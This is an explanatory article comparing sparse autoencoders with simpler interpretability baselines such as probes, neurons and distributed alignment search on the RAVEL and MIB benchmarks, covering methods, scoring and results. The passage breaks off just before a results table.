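# Benchmark comparisons of newer interpretability methods with simple baselines

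## The methods being compared and what counts as a simple baseline

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine the numbers inside a neural network, and change them while it runs, to work out how it computes its outputs. For language models, the most discussed tool of recent years is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that rewrites a model's internal state as a short list of active units, in the hope that each unit stands for one concept a person could name. Since 2024, several groups have compared SAEs on shared tests with much simpler alternatives: a simple classifier, a difference between two averages, the model's raw internal numbers, or a written instruction. The SAEs often did worse, but how much that means depends on how each method works and what the experimenters gave it to work with.

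### Activation vectors and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one list of numbers per token, called the activation vector. This list has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a tiny research model, and 4,096 in the larger Llama2-7B. Most of the tests are on the residual stream, the running total that links the layers. Each layer takes this total as input and adds its own result to it, so what an early layer adds can reach the output directly.

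A neuron is a single coordinate of an activation vector. Reading neurons one at a time is the obvious way to start, but it mostly doesn't work. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a direction across many neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many concepts. This is possible because a 512-dimensional space has only 512 directions at exact right angles but far more that are nearly at right angles, and the interference between them stays small if only a few concepts come up on any one token. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and Bricken and colleagues found that a neuron can serve several concepts even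 without it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) point out that there is little reason to expect concepts in the residual stream to line up with single coordinates.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the superposition hypothesis is right, each activation vector is a sum of a few concept directions from a very long list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to recover that list in two steps. First, its encoder takes an activation vector x and computes one number for each latent, which is a unit of the SAE's dictionary. There are usually many more latents than neurons.

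z = ReLU(Ex + b)

Training sets the weights E and the offsets b. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and a latent at zero is inactive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum. Each latent has its own fixed direction d, and contributes that direction in proportion to its activity:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

where c is a constant offset. The encoder detects and the decoder represents, so Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat the decoder direction as the thing a latent stands for. Many SAE papers call the latents "features", a word that other papers use for any direction or subspace, whatever method found it.

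Training needs no concept labels. Researchers run the model over a large body of text, collect its activation vectors, and adjust the SAE's weights to lower a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with the total activity of the latents and so pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. The directions d must have a fixed length, or the penalty must take their length into account. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making every z tiny and every d huge. Some newer designs get sparsity without this penalty. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the k most active latents and sets the rest to zero. The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues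 (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

A toy case shows the trade-off. Take an activation of two numbers, x = (3, 4), and an SAE with three latents whose decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with no decoder offset. Suppose the encoder computes:

- z₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = ReLU(−1) = 0
- z₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁) = ReLU(−2) = 0
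- z₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) = ReLU(5) = 5

The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction from one active latent. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. An encoder that produced z = (3, 4, 0) would also reconstruct x perfectly, but its loss would be 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, so training pushes towards the single latent. Training also pushes z₃ slightly below 5, because at z₃ = 4.95 the squared error is 0.0025 and the penalty falls to 0.495, for a total loss of 0.4975. Templeton and colleagues list this systematic underestimate, which they call shrinkage, among the flaws of the L1 penalty, and think it does significant harm.

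Training gives a latent a direction but no label, so researchers usually have a language model write one. In the procedure Cunningham and colleagues used, a language model is given passages on which the latent is active and describes what they have in common. It then predicts, from the description alone, how active the latent will be on other passages. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the latent's interpretability score. Among the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, a latent for the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55, while one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning the description was useless for predicting activity. Automatic labels can therefore be wrong, which matters a good deal to anyone who later picks latents by their labels.

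### Why SAEs raised hopes, and why their own loss could not confirm them

The first results favoured SAEs over neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on the 512 neurons of their one-layer model. One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active. They found only one neuron with Arabic text among its strongest examples, and it had a single such example. Cunningham and colleagues found that SAE latents got higher interpretability scores than neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, though the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last. Anthropic's announcement of the one-layer work, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, described the next main obstacle to interpreting large models as "engineering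 rather than science".

In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and sycophantic praise. When they set the praise latent to five times its maximum activation, the model congratulated a user on inventing the phrase "stop and smell the roses". SAEs were appealing partly because one training run yields millions of directions that researchers can search afterwards, whereas a classifier needs a separate dataset for each concept. An SAE might also reveal concepts that nobody was looking for.

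Nobody had a way to check that the latents were the model's own concepts, and low reconstruction error does not show that they are. In the toy case above, the single latent for "French legal text" gives the lower loss even if the model actually stores two unrelated facts, with 3 units of "this is French" along the first coordinate and 4 units of "this is a legal text" along the second. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example, in which an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could in theory devote one latent to each possible activation vector, reconstructing everything perfectly and explaining nothing. It also describes a more ordinary failure called feature absorption, in which a latent for "starts with S" is active on 95 per cent of such words but inactive on an arbitrary remainder, because more specific latents represent those words instead and the sparser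 code lowers the training loss.

The researchers who built SAEs acknowledged that SAEs are hard to evaluate. Bricken and colleagues looked for an equivalent of the test loss that guides most machine learning. They tried a measure of total information, but it did not track how interpretable the latents seemed, so they used a mixture of signals that included inspecting the latents. Templeton and colleagues list "Inability to Evaluate" among their limitations and report that a different sparsity penalty improved the proxy metrics but made the latents harder to interpret, for reasons they could not identify. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, still starts from the fact that a language model's "true features" are unknown, so designers choose between SAE variants based on small differences in proxy scores.

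### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can get around this by choosing in advance a concept for which people can identify the right answer, then testing how well a method finds it. *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values track the presence or absence of a single concept that can be described in ordinary language. With examples that do and don't contain the concept, researchers can measure how well a feature tracks it.

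The standard tool is the linear probe, which computes a score w·x + b from an activation vector x. Training chooses the weights w and the offset b so that the score is high on examples with a given property and low on the others. Researchers deliberately keep probes this simple because a sufficiently powerful classifier could extract information that is present only in a highly tangled form. The encoder for an SAE latent also computes a weighted sum plus an offset, so Jørgensen and Hansen describe an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. This makes the ordinary probe a natural baseline for comparison. Both are linear detectors, but the probe is trained to detect a particular concept, while the SAE is trained to reconstruct activations.

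Many studies score detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. If two positive examples score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negative ones score 0.5 and 0.1, three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a cut-off.

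A probe with an AUROC near 1 shows that the information is there and easy to extract. It does not show that the model uses it. For that, researchers change the activation and watch the output, and the most common way is the interchange intervention. The example in Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, runs as follows:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the value of the feature that supposedly holds a city's continent.
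2. Run it on "Paris is in the continent of", and partway through overwrite that feature with the value from the Tokyo run.
3. Check the answer. If it changes from "Europe" to "Asia", the feature carries the continent.
4. Make the same replacement while the model processes "People in Paris speak". If the answer is still "French", the feature carries the continent without dragging the language along.

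Because the new value comes from a real input, it is less likely than added noise or a value of zero to put the model in a state it would never otherwise reach.

SAEs have a disadvantage that neurons and rotations don't. Replacing latents requires encoding the activation vector into latents and decoding it back, which loses information unless the SAE's reconstruction error is zero. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) measured the effect of this loss without replacing any latents. Passing an early-layer vector through one of its four SAEs cut the model's accuracy on where cities are to about half, while another SAE lowered it by only 5 points. Jørgensen and Hansen use a correction from Templeton and colleagues, computing what the SAE failed to reconstruct and adding it back after the edit. Whether a study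 makes this correction can affect its result.

### Four choices in every comparison

A finding such as "neurons did as well as SAE latents" compares two experimental setups. Each setup includes the coordinates the method works in, how the experimenters pick the relevant ones, the amount of labelled data, and the definition of success.

The coordinates come from a featurizer, which is any map from an activation vector to a new set of numbers. SAEs and rotations are both featurizers, and using raw neurons amounts to a featurizer that changes nothing. Selecting the relevant coordinates is a separate step. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for locating concepts and mechanisms inside models, applies the same supervised selection method to neurons, SAE latents and principal components (the directions along which activations vary most). This method, differential binary masking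 (DBM), learns which existing coordinates to intervene on. Because the selection method is the same, differences between the scores reflect the coordinates. Huang and colleagues instead selected SAE latents with a classifier that predicts the attribute, and neurons with a mask trained on interventions, the same operation their test scores. The neurons' selection method was therefore better matched to the test, so a gap between neurons and SAEs in that study reflects both the coordinates and how they were selected.

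Selecting latents by their automatic labels is even riskier, since a bad description can cause a good latent to be overlooked. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents to concepts using tagged posts from the Stack Exchange question sites. When they used SAEs for steering, which means changing a model's output through its activations, they got far better results than earlier work had reported.

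It is easy to miscount how much labelled data a method uses. Huang and colleagues list the SAE as having no supervision, which is true of its training, but the classifier that picked its latents used attribute labels. A comparison can also favour the SAE by giving the probe few labelled examples. Templeton and colleagues built each probe from the same handful of prompts that had identified the latent, subtracting the activations on the negative example or examples from those on the positive ones. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions, and most failed to steer the model. This comparison is fair for someone who has only a few examples and access to a trained SAE, but a probe built from hundreds of examples might do much better. Templeton and colleagues say the SAE's advantage may not prove compelling in practice.

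How a benchmark scores outputs can also change how the methods rank. In *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering text, a language model rates from 0 to 2 how fully a passage incorporates a concept, with instructions to ignore grammar and coherence. A method that made the model repeat "baseball" endlessly might do well on that rating alone. The overall score is the harmonic mean of this rating and ratings for fluency and for following the user's instruction, so a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero.

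| Method | Coordinates | How the relevant ones are picked | Labelled data for the concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons with DBM | Raw coordinates | Learned mask | Interventions with known right answers |
| SAE latents with DBM | SAE dictionary | Learned mask | The same, for the mask only |
| SAE latents with automatic labels | SAE dictionary | Match between description and concept | None |
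| Linear probe | Raw coordinates | Learned weights on all of them | Examples with and without the concept |
| Difference-in-means (DiffMean) | One direction, the gap between two averages | No separate step | Examples with and without the concept |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | A learned subspace | No separate step | Interventions with known right answers |
| Prompting | None | No separate step | None |

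### Baselines and skylines

A baseline is a simple method, and if a more complex method can't beat it on a task, there is no reason to use the complex one for that task. A skyline is a method that gets more supervision than the one under test, and its score shows what is attainable. Chaudhary and Geiger use both terms in a study of four sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which tests whether GPT-2 small, an early language model, represents a city's country separately from its continent. Neurons were the baseline and DAS was the skyline. DAS uses interventions to learn a subspace whose replacement changes the model's output as a hypothesis predicts. The score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other fact stays the same. DAS scored about 95 per cent in the first seven layers, and neurons scored about 70. The best SAE roughly matched the neurons, and the other three scored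 lower.

The gap between the SAEs and DAS shows that the model has separate linear subspaces for country and continent, so an SAE could in principle have had latents that span them. But the gap is weaker evidence against SAEs than it looks, because DAS was trained on exactly this task and tested on interventions from the same 40 cities, while the SAEs were trained on general text and task labels were used only to select among their latents with the mask.

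The failure to beat the neurons is harder to excuse, because both sides had the same kind of mask and the same labels, and the neurons were available without extra work. The neurons were also not a strong baseline. In layer 1, the mask for "country" selected 89 per cent of all neurons. Replacing them changed the country 96 per cent of the time but left the continent intact only 46 per cent of the time. This is close to overwriting the whole vector, which would leave the continent right whenever the two cities shared one.

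Linear probes and DiffMean are hard to classify as either simple baselines or newer methods. They take little compute, but they need labelled examples of each concept. A probe is a true baseline for someone who has those labels, because they would use it if SAEs did not exist. But someone who wants to find out what a model represents without knowing what to look for can't use a probe, and its score only shows what they could have achieved with labels. There is a similar doubt about prompting. The user only has to write one sentence, yet Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair rival in steering tests, since the models in question were trained specifically to follow instructions. That objection doesn't matter to a practitioner who only wants the text to mention baseball, since the training has already happened and the prompt works.

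## RAVEL: separating facts about the same entity

Until 2024 nobody had compared SAEs, probes and intervention-trained methods on the same test of whether they can isolate a concept. Huang and colleagues built RAVEL (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models) to do this. When a language model reads "Paris", the activation vector for that word encodes the city's country, language, continent and other facts. RAVEL measures how well a method can change one of these facts while leaving the rest alone. The SAE scored near the bottom, but it had handicaps largely unrelated to the quality of its latents.

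### Entities, attributes and held-out data

RAVEL covers five types of entity with 23 attributes between them, and every entity has a value for each attribute of its type.

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Prompt templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 3,552 | 150 |
| Nobel laureate | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 928 | 100 |
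| Verb | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular form | 986 | 60 |
| Physical object | Biological category, colour, size, texture | 563 | 60 |
| Occupation | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 50 |

The attributes depend on each other to different degrees. A city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. Latitude and longitude are much less closely related, though both are numbers of the same kind. Some prompts for an attribute are ordinary sentences, and others are fragments of JSON, a data format. RAVEL also includes Wikipedia sentences that mention an entity but don't prompt for any of its attributes.

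An edit can only be judged on facts the model already gets right, so Huang and colleagues kept the entities and templates on which the model was most accurate. For Llama2-7B, this left 2,800 entities, and the model's accuracy on the prompts was between 94 and 97 per cent, depending on the entity type.

RAVEL holds out test data in two ways. The Entity setting uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for testing, with the same templates throughout. The Context setting splits the templates in the same proportions and keeps the entities the same. New entities can be much harder than new templates. Almost every verb has its own past tense, so a linear probe trained on some verbs got none of the past tenses right for unseen verbs, but it got essentially all of them right when only the templates were new.

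### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

The experimenters copy a candidate "continent" feature from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris, then use two of the model's answers to see how much information about Tokyo was transferred.

| What the edit replaces | "Paris is in the continent of" | "People in Paris speak" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Europe | French |
| Only the continent | Asia | French |
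| Everything about the city | Asia | Japanese |

The middle row is the goal. It is slightly odd, because editing a perfect "country" feature would make the model place Paris in both Japan and Europe. But RAVEL tests whether the model stores two facts separately, so the edited model's answers don't have to be consistent with each other. Some pairs of facts may not be separable. Most time-zone answers begin with the name of a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai", so it is hard to see how an edit could change every trace of the continent without changing the time zone.

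RAVEL turns such answers into three scores:

- Cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the second entity's value.
- Iso, short for isolation, is the share of prompts about another attribute on which the original answer survives, averaged over all the other attributes.
- Disentangle is (Cause + Iso) / 2.

Suppose the target is "continent" and the answer switches correctly on 80 of 100 continent prompts, so Cause is 0.80. The original answer stays the same on 60 per cent of country prompts, 90 per cent of language prompts, 95 per cent each of latitude and longitude prompts, and 50 per cent of time-zone prompts. Iso is (0.60 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.50) / 5 = 0.78, and Disentangle is (0.80 + 0.78) / 2 = 0.79. The score for cities is the average over all six attributes, and the headline score is the average over the five entity types.

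Replacing the whole activation vector can't score well on this measure. If the new vector contained all the information about Tokyo, every answer would switch, giving a Cause score of 1, an Iso score of 0 and a Disentangle score of 0.5. Iso would rise above zero only where the two cities shared a value, as Rome and Paris share a continent. On Llama2-7B, replacing the whole vector scored even lower, about 0.4, probably because the experimenters replaced it only at the last token of the entity's name, while earlier tokens still carried information about the original entity.

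An edit with no effect would also score about half on Disentangle (roughly 48 per cent, or a little more if some pairs share a value). Its Iso score would be close to the model's own accuracy, which averages 95 per cent over the five types, and its Cause score would be near zero. A method that scores around 50 may therefore have separated the attributes to some extent, or it may have swapped nearly everything or nearly nothing.

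### How DBM, DAS and MDAS learn what to replace

Differential binary masking (DBM) gives each neuron a trainable number m, which a sigmoid function σ converts into a mixing weight s between 0 and 1:

s = σ(m / T)

new value = (1 − s) × original value + s × value from the second entity

The temperature T falls during training, which forces each neuron towards a yes or a no. With m = 0.5, for instance, s is 0.51 at T = 10 and 0.99 at T = 0.1. The loss is

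L(DBM) = CE(answer after the edit, second entity's value) + λ‖m‖₁

where CE is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired answer. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. The second term penalises large masks.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) can also copy directions that run across many neurons. It learns k directions at right angles to each other, which form the rows of a matrix W, and replaces only the part of the activation that lies along them:

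new vector = h + WᵀW(h′ − h)

Here h is the activation for the original entity and h′ the one for the second entity. Take h = (2, 1), h′ = (1, 8) and a single direction (0.6, 0.8). The original has 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 units along this direction and the second entity has 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 8 = 7, so the edit adds 5 units of (0.6, 0.8) and gives (5, 5). No yes-or-no mask on the two neurons could do this, because it can only pick each coordinate from one vector or the other. DAS minimises the same cross-entropy as DBM, without the mask penalty:

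L(DAS) = CE(answer after the edit, second entity's value)

Neither loss includes any cost for damage to other attributes. Huang and colleagues therefore added one, and called the resulting methods multi-task DBM (MDBM) and multi-task DAS (MDAS). For each attribute other than the target, the extra loss is the cross-entropy between the answer after the edit and the original entity's value. The total is

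L(MDAS) = L(DAS) + average of the extra losses over the other attributes

The two parts correspond to Cause and Iso, so MDAS trains directly on what the benchmark measures. Researchers can choose how to balance them. For example, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses MDAS to isolate a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B and samples language examples five times as often as examples of other attributes.

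A method trained on the test's own objective may learn to steer the model instead of finding a feature the model already uses. Testing on held-out entities and templates gives some protection. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a more powerful method could pass the test without finding an isolated feature. It trains a second network to choose which tokens to edit as well as which directions. If that network had access to the attribute named in the prompt, it could pass both halves of the test by making an effective edit only when the question concerned the target attribute. Sun, Huang and colleagues therefore hid this part of the prompt from the network. With this and other safeguards, HyperDAS scored 84.7 per cent on Llama3-8B, against 76.0 for MDAS.

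### Results on Llama2-7B

Huang and colleagues edited the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name, in layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other types. They also tested principal components and an adversarial linear probe. The probe learns a subspace that a linear classifier needs to recover the attribute, and they then swapped that subspace. The table gives Disentangle scores in per cent.

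| Method | Role of the labels | Entity | Context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole activation | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | A classifier picks components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | A classifier picks latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | The probe learns a subspace | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM on neurons | Interventions train the mask, for Cause only | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| MDBM on neurons | Interventions train the mask, for Cause and Iso | 53.7 | 53.9 |
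| DAS | Interventions train the subspace, for Cause only | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | Interventions train the subspace, for Cause and Iso | 60.1 | 65.6 |

These are single runs, so a gap of 0.2 points between the SAE and the adversarial probe means little, although Chanin found that Disentangle scores barely moved across reruns of a later version of the test. The clearest result is that the learned subspaces did best, especially MDAS. On unseen cities, MDAS scored 89.8 per cent on Iso, compared with 51.3 for plain DAS, but its Cause score was 57.1, compared with 73.0, so it was worse at changing the target fact but did much less damage to others. Even MDAS could not cleanly separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. All five methods that learned from labels had trouble with these pairs, which suggests that the model itself stores these facts in an entangled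 form.

On unseen verbs, MDAS had a lower Disentangle score than plain DAS (49.5 against 51.8). That score combined an Iso of 90.2 with a Cause of only 8.8, about what an edit that does almost nothing would get.

The SAE's 48.6 and the 52.2 for neurons are also close to the 48 per cent that an empty edit would score. For the "language" attribute of unseen cities, the SAE had an Iso of 91.8 and a Cause of 5.0, so its edit hardly ever changed the language. Neurons with DBM had the same problem on some attributes, such as the size of physical objects, where their Iso was 98.0 and their Cause 2.0. DBM therefore ranked above the SAE, but both results were weak, and the SAE beat DBM on verbs in both settings.

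### What the SAE's score can and cannot show

The SAE's lower score doesn't prove that its latents are worse coordinates than neurons, because the latents were chosen with a classifier, while the neurons' mask was trained using interventions. The classifier had an L1 penalty that pushed its weights towards zero, and Huang and colleagues swapped the latents whose weight exceeded a threshold. A latent that predicts the continent may not be one the model uses to answer questions about it. An L1 penalty also tends to discard redundant predictors. If four latents all carried the continent, the classifier might keep only one, and the other three would still push the answer towards the original city's continent. That would produce high Iso and low Cause, which is what the SAE shows on most city attributes. Huang and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty, but this only partly deals with the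 problem.

The principal components make a better comparison for the SAE, because the same kind of classifier selected both the components and the SAE's features. The SAE scored 9.1 points higher on unseen entities and 7.7 higher on unseen contexts. But the lead could come largely from the size of the edits. For most attributes, the components worked best when the classifier selected as many as possible, which brings their score closer to that of swapping the whole vector, about 40. The SAE made smaller edits, which bring its score closer to that of changing nothing, about 48.

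The SAE was also a custom model, with 16,384 latents for activation vectors of 4,096 numbers. For each entity type, its training data came from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mention one of the training entities. This data was relevant but very small by later standards, since the SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained for SAEBench each processed 500 million tokens. A poor score for one small SAE is therefore weak evidence about how well a larger one could perform.

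Reconstruction error may not explain the SAE's low score. When Karvonen and colleagues ran RAVEL on their own SAEs, adding back the part that the SAEs failed to reconstruct often lowered Disentangle by about 0.02. Perhaps that part still contains information about the original city and works against the swap.

### The same mask for SAEs and neurons

Chaudhary and Geiger removed the difference in selection by using the same kind of mask for the neurons and the four GPT-2 small SAEs they tested. OpenAI's is a TopK SAE, Joseph Bloom's has the standard design, and the two from Apollo Research have an extra training objective that keeps the model's final output close to the original.

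GPT-2 small can recall few facts, so Chaudhary and Geiger made the task easy. They put five solved examples before each question and kept only the 40 cities whose name is a single token and whose country and continent the model gave correctly. Pairing each city with all 40 gave 1,600 interventions on country and 1,600 on continent, of which 70 per cent were used for training and 20 per cent for testing. They tested on the same cities used in training to give the SAEs their best chance.

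The Disentangle scores below, in per cent, are for two of the model's layers.

| Coordinates | Layer 1, country | Layer 1, continent | Layer 5, country | Layer 5, continent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| The two Apollo SAEs | 54, 59 | 52, 57 | 44, 44 | 40, 39 |

A trained mask did not lift any of the SAEs clearly above the neurons, so bad selection can't be the whole explanation for weak SAE results. But the neurons barely separated country from continent. In layer 1, their "country" mask came close to overwriting the whole vector, while their "continent" mask swapped only 12 per cent of the neurons. The continent mask preserved the country 97 per cent of the time and gave the desired continent 48 per cent of the time, which is about what one would expect from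 swapping nothing if roughly half of the city pairs share a continent.

The same is largely true of the OpenAI SAE. In layer 1, its mask for the country swapped about 70 per cent of the active latents and preserved the continent 51 per cent of the time, 5 percentage points more often than the neurons did.

Reconstructing layer-1 activations with one of the Apollo SAEs, without a swap, reportedly left the model with 1 per cent accuracy on countries. With the swap, the model produced the desired country 86 per cent of the time using the same SAE. Both operations use the same decoder, so it is hard to see how both figures can be right. The 1 per cent figure is therefore not good evidence that this SAE destroys the model's knowledge.

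Karvonen and colleagues adopted the trained mask for SAEBench, training it on equal numbers of Cause and Iso examples. Their version covers only cities and Nobel laureates, with three attributes each, and leaves out awkward attributes such as latitude and birth year. They ran it on Gemma-2-2B, a newer model than Llama2-7B, where the skyline, a combination of MDAS and a mask, reached 0.87. On the same model, Chanin measured 0.706 for a published SAE with about 65,000 latents, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.717 for a newly trained one. Both SAE scores are far above the original 48.6 per cent, but the model, the SAEs, the attributes and the selection method all changed, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from better latents. Mueller and colleagues later used RAVEL's city data to compare SAE latents with neurons on models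 larger than GPT-2 small.

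## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark: locating variables and circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, extends interchange interventions from facts about cities to arithmetic, grammar and multiple-choice questions. It has two tracks. In the variable track, a method has to find where a model holds one intermediate quantity, such as the carry in an addition. In the circuit track, it has to find which of the model's components and connections produce the answer. SAEs are among the baselines only in the variable track, where their latents did no better than raw neurons selected by the same procedure. The circuit methods all rank connections by estimated importance. Most did far better than chance, but the more elaborate ones did not always beat a simpler predecessor.

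### Tasks, models and hidden test data

The two tracks share four tasks, and the variable track adds part of RAVEL. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a later competition built on MIB, lists the size of each dataset.

| Task | Example | Training examples | Examples per test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" (Mary) | 10,000 | 1,000 |
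| Two-digit arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | 34,400 additions, 17,400 subtractions | 1,000 of each |
| Multiple-choice questions (MCQA) | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four options | 110 | 50 |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) | School science questions with four options | 2,251 easy, 1,119 hard | 1,188 easy, 586 hard |
| RAVEL, cities only | "Paris is on the continent of" | 100,000 | 1,000 |

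Interpretability researchers have long favoured IOI and arithmetic. Mueller and colleagues added the two multiple-choice tasks because few people had studied them. The MCQA questions contain their own answers, so they test how a model handles the format rather than what it knows.

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Mueller and colleagues mostly used model-task pairs with at least 75 per cent accuracy, because it makes little sense to look for the mechanism behind a task the model can't do. RAVEL is an exception, with Gemma-2 at 70.5 per cent and Llama-3.1 at 66.5. In the variable track, they also dropped every example on which the model got the original input or its partner wrong.

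MIB pairs each example with a counterfactual input, a second prompt from which an intervention takes its replacement values. The choice of counterfactual largely determines what a test measures. For instance, if every addition problem were paired with another that had the same carry, an edit that changed nothing would get a perfect score for finding the carry. MIB therefore fixes the pairs in advance, so that everyone who uses the benchmark works with the same ones.

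Most tasks have a public and a private test set. Developers upload their featurizer or circuit to a leaderboard, which scores it on the private set. In IOI, the private sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public data. This makes it hard to tune a method to the test. However, the private questions have the same format as the public ones, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the method would work on a differently worded task.

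### Turning a hypothesis into a small causal model

RAVEL tests whether an edit changes one fact and leaves the others unchanged. MIB generalises this by having researchers write a small program that describes how they think the model gets its answer. This program is called a causal model, and its intermediate values are the variables that a method has to locate.

For addition, the hypothesis is the method children learn at school. Write the two numbers as tens digits A and B and ones digits a and b. Then

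carry = 1 if a + b is 10 or more, otherwise 0

last digit = (a + b) mod 10

leading digits = A + B + carry

Suppose someone claims that a certain feature in Llama-3.1 holds the carry. With 17 + 25 as the original input and 30 + 47 as the counterfactual, the test runs as follows:

1. Run the causal model on 17 + 25. Since 7 + 5 = 12, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. Run it on 30 + 47. Since 0 + 7 = 7, the carry is 0.
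3. Run it on 17 + 25 again, but force the carry to 0. The last digit is still 2 and the leading digit is now 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the prediction is 32.
4. Run the language model on 17 + 25 and overwrite the candidate feature with its value from the run on 30 + 47. If the model answers 32, it agrees with the prediction.

A wrong answer of 42 would suggest that the edit did nothing, and 77 would suggest that it copied over the whole sum. The answer 32 is correct for neither input, so the language model is unlikely to produce it unless the edit changed the carry and little else.

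The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of pairs on which the two edited models give the same output:

accuracy = (pairs on which the outputs agree) / (all pairs)

The causal model for multiple-choice questions first finds the position of the correct option, then looks up the letter at that position. For the question about the box, the options might be A (gray), B (black), C (white) and D (brown), so the position is 4 and the answer is D. Suppose a counterfactual question labels its options M, K, R and T, and the second is correct. Replacing only the position with the counterfactual's value should make the language model output B, the second letter in the original question. Replacing only the answer letter should make it output K. A method that confuses the two variables will get one of these wrong.

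### One selection method for neurons, principal components and latents

Mueller and colleagues tested five baselines. One swaps the whole activation vector. Three use differential binary masking (DBM) to choose among existing coordinates, with one each for neurons, principal components and SAE latents. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a new subspace. Training uses the causal model's predictions as the right answers, even when the output should stay the same, so on the RAVEL data DAS works much like the multi-task version that Huang and colleagues called MDAS.

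MIB improves on the original RAVEL comparison mainly by using DBM for all three sets of coordinates, where RAVEL used different selection methods for the SAE's latents and the neurons. Chaudhary and Geiger had already used the same kind of mask for both, but only on GPT-2 small. MIB does so on two much larger models and several kinds of variable. It also replaces RAVEL's small custom SAE with Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, two published collections of SAEs for these models. After each edit, the experimenters add back what the SAE failed to reconstruct.

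The comparison is still somewhat uneven because the added part comes from the original input. A mask that swapped every latent would therefore leave some of the original in place, whereas a mask that swapped every neuron would leave none. A mask also learns nothing about a latent that is inactive on every training pair, because mixing zero with zero gives zero at any weight. MCQA has only 110 training questions, so some latents that matter on the test questions may never have been active during training. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they did not search exhaustively for the best training settings for any baseline.

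They also trained the masks without penalizing their size, so a high score for neurons doesn't mean that only a few neurons hold the variable. The mask might have swapped most of the vector, as it did for a city's country in GPT-2 small.

### What the variable track found

For each layer, Mueller and colleagues tried a few token positions and kept the best one. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer's accuracy in brackets. "Answer order" is the position of the correct option.

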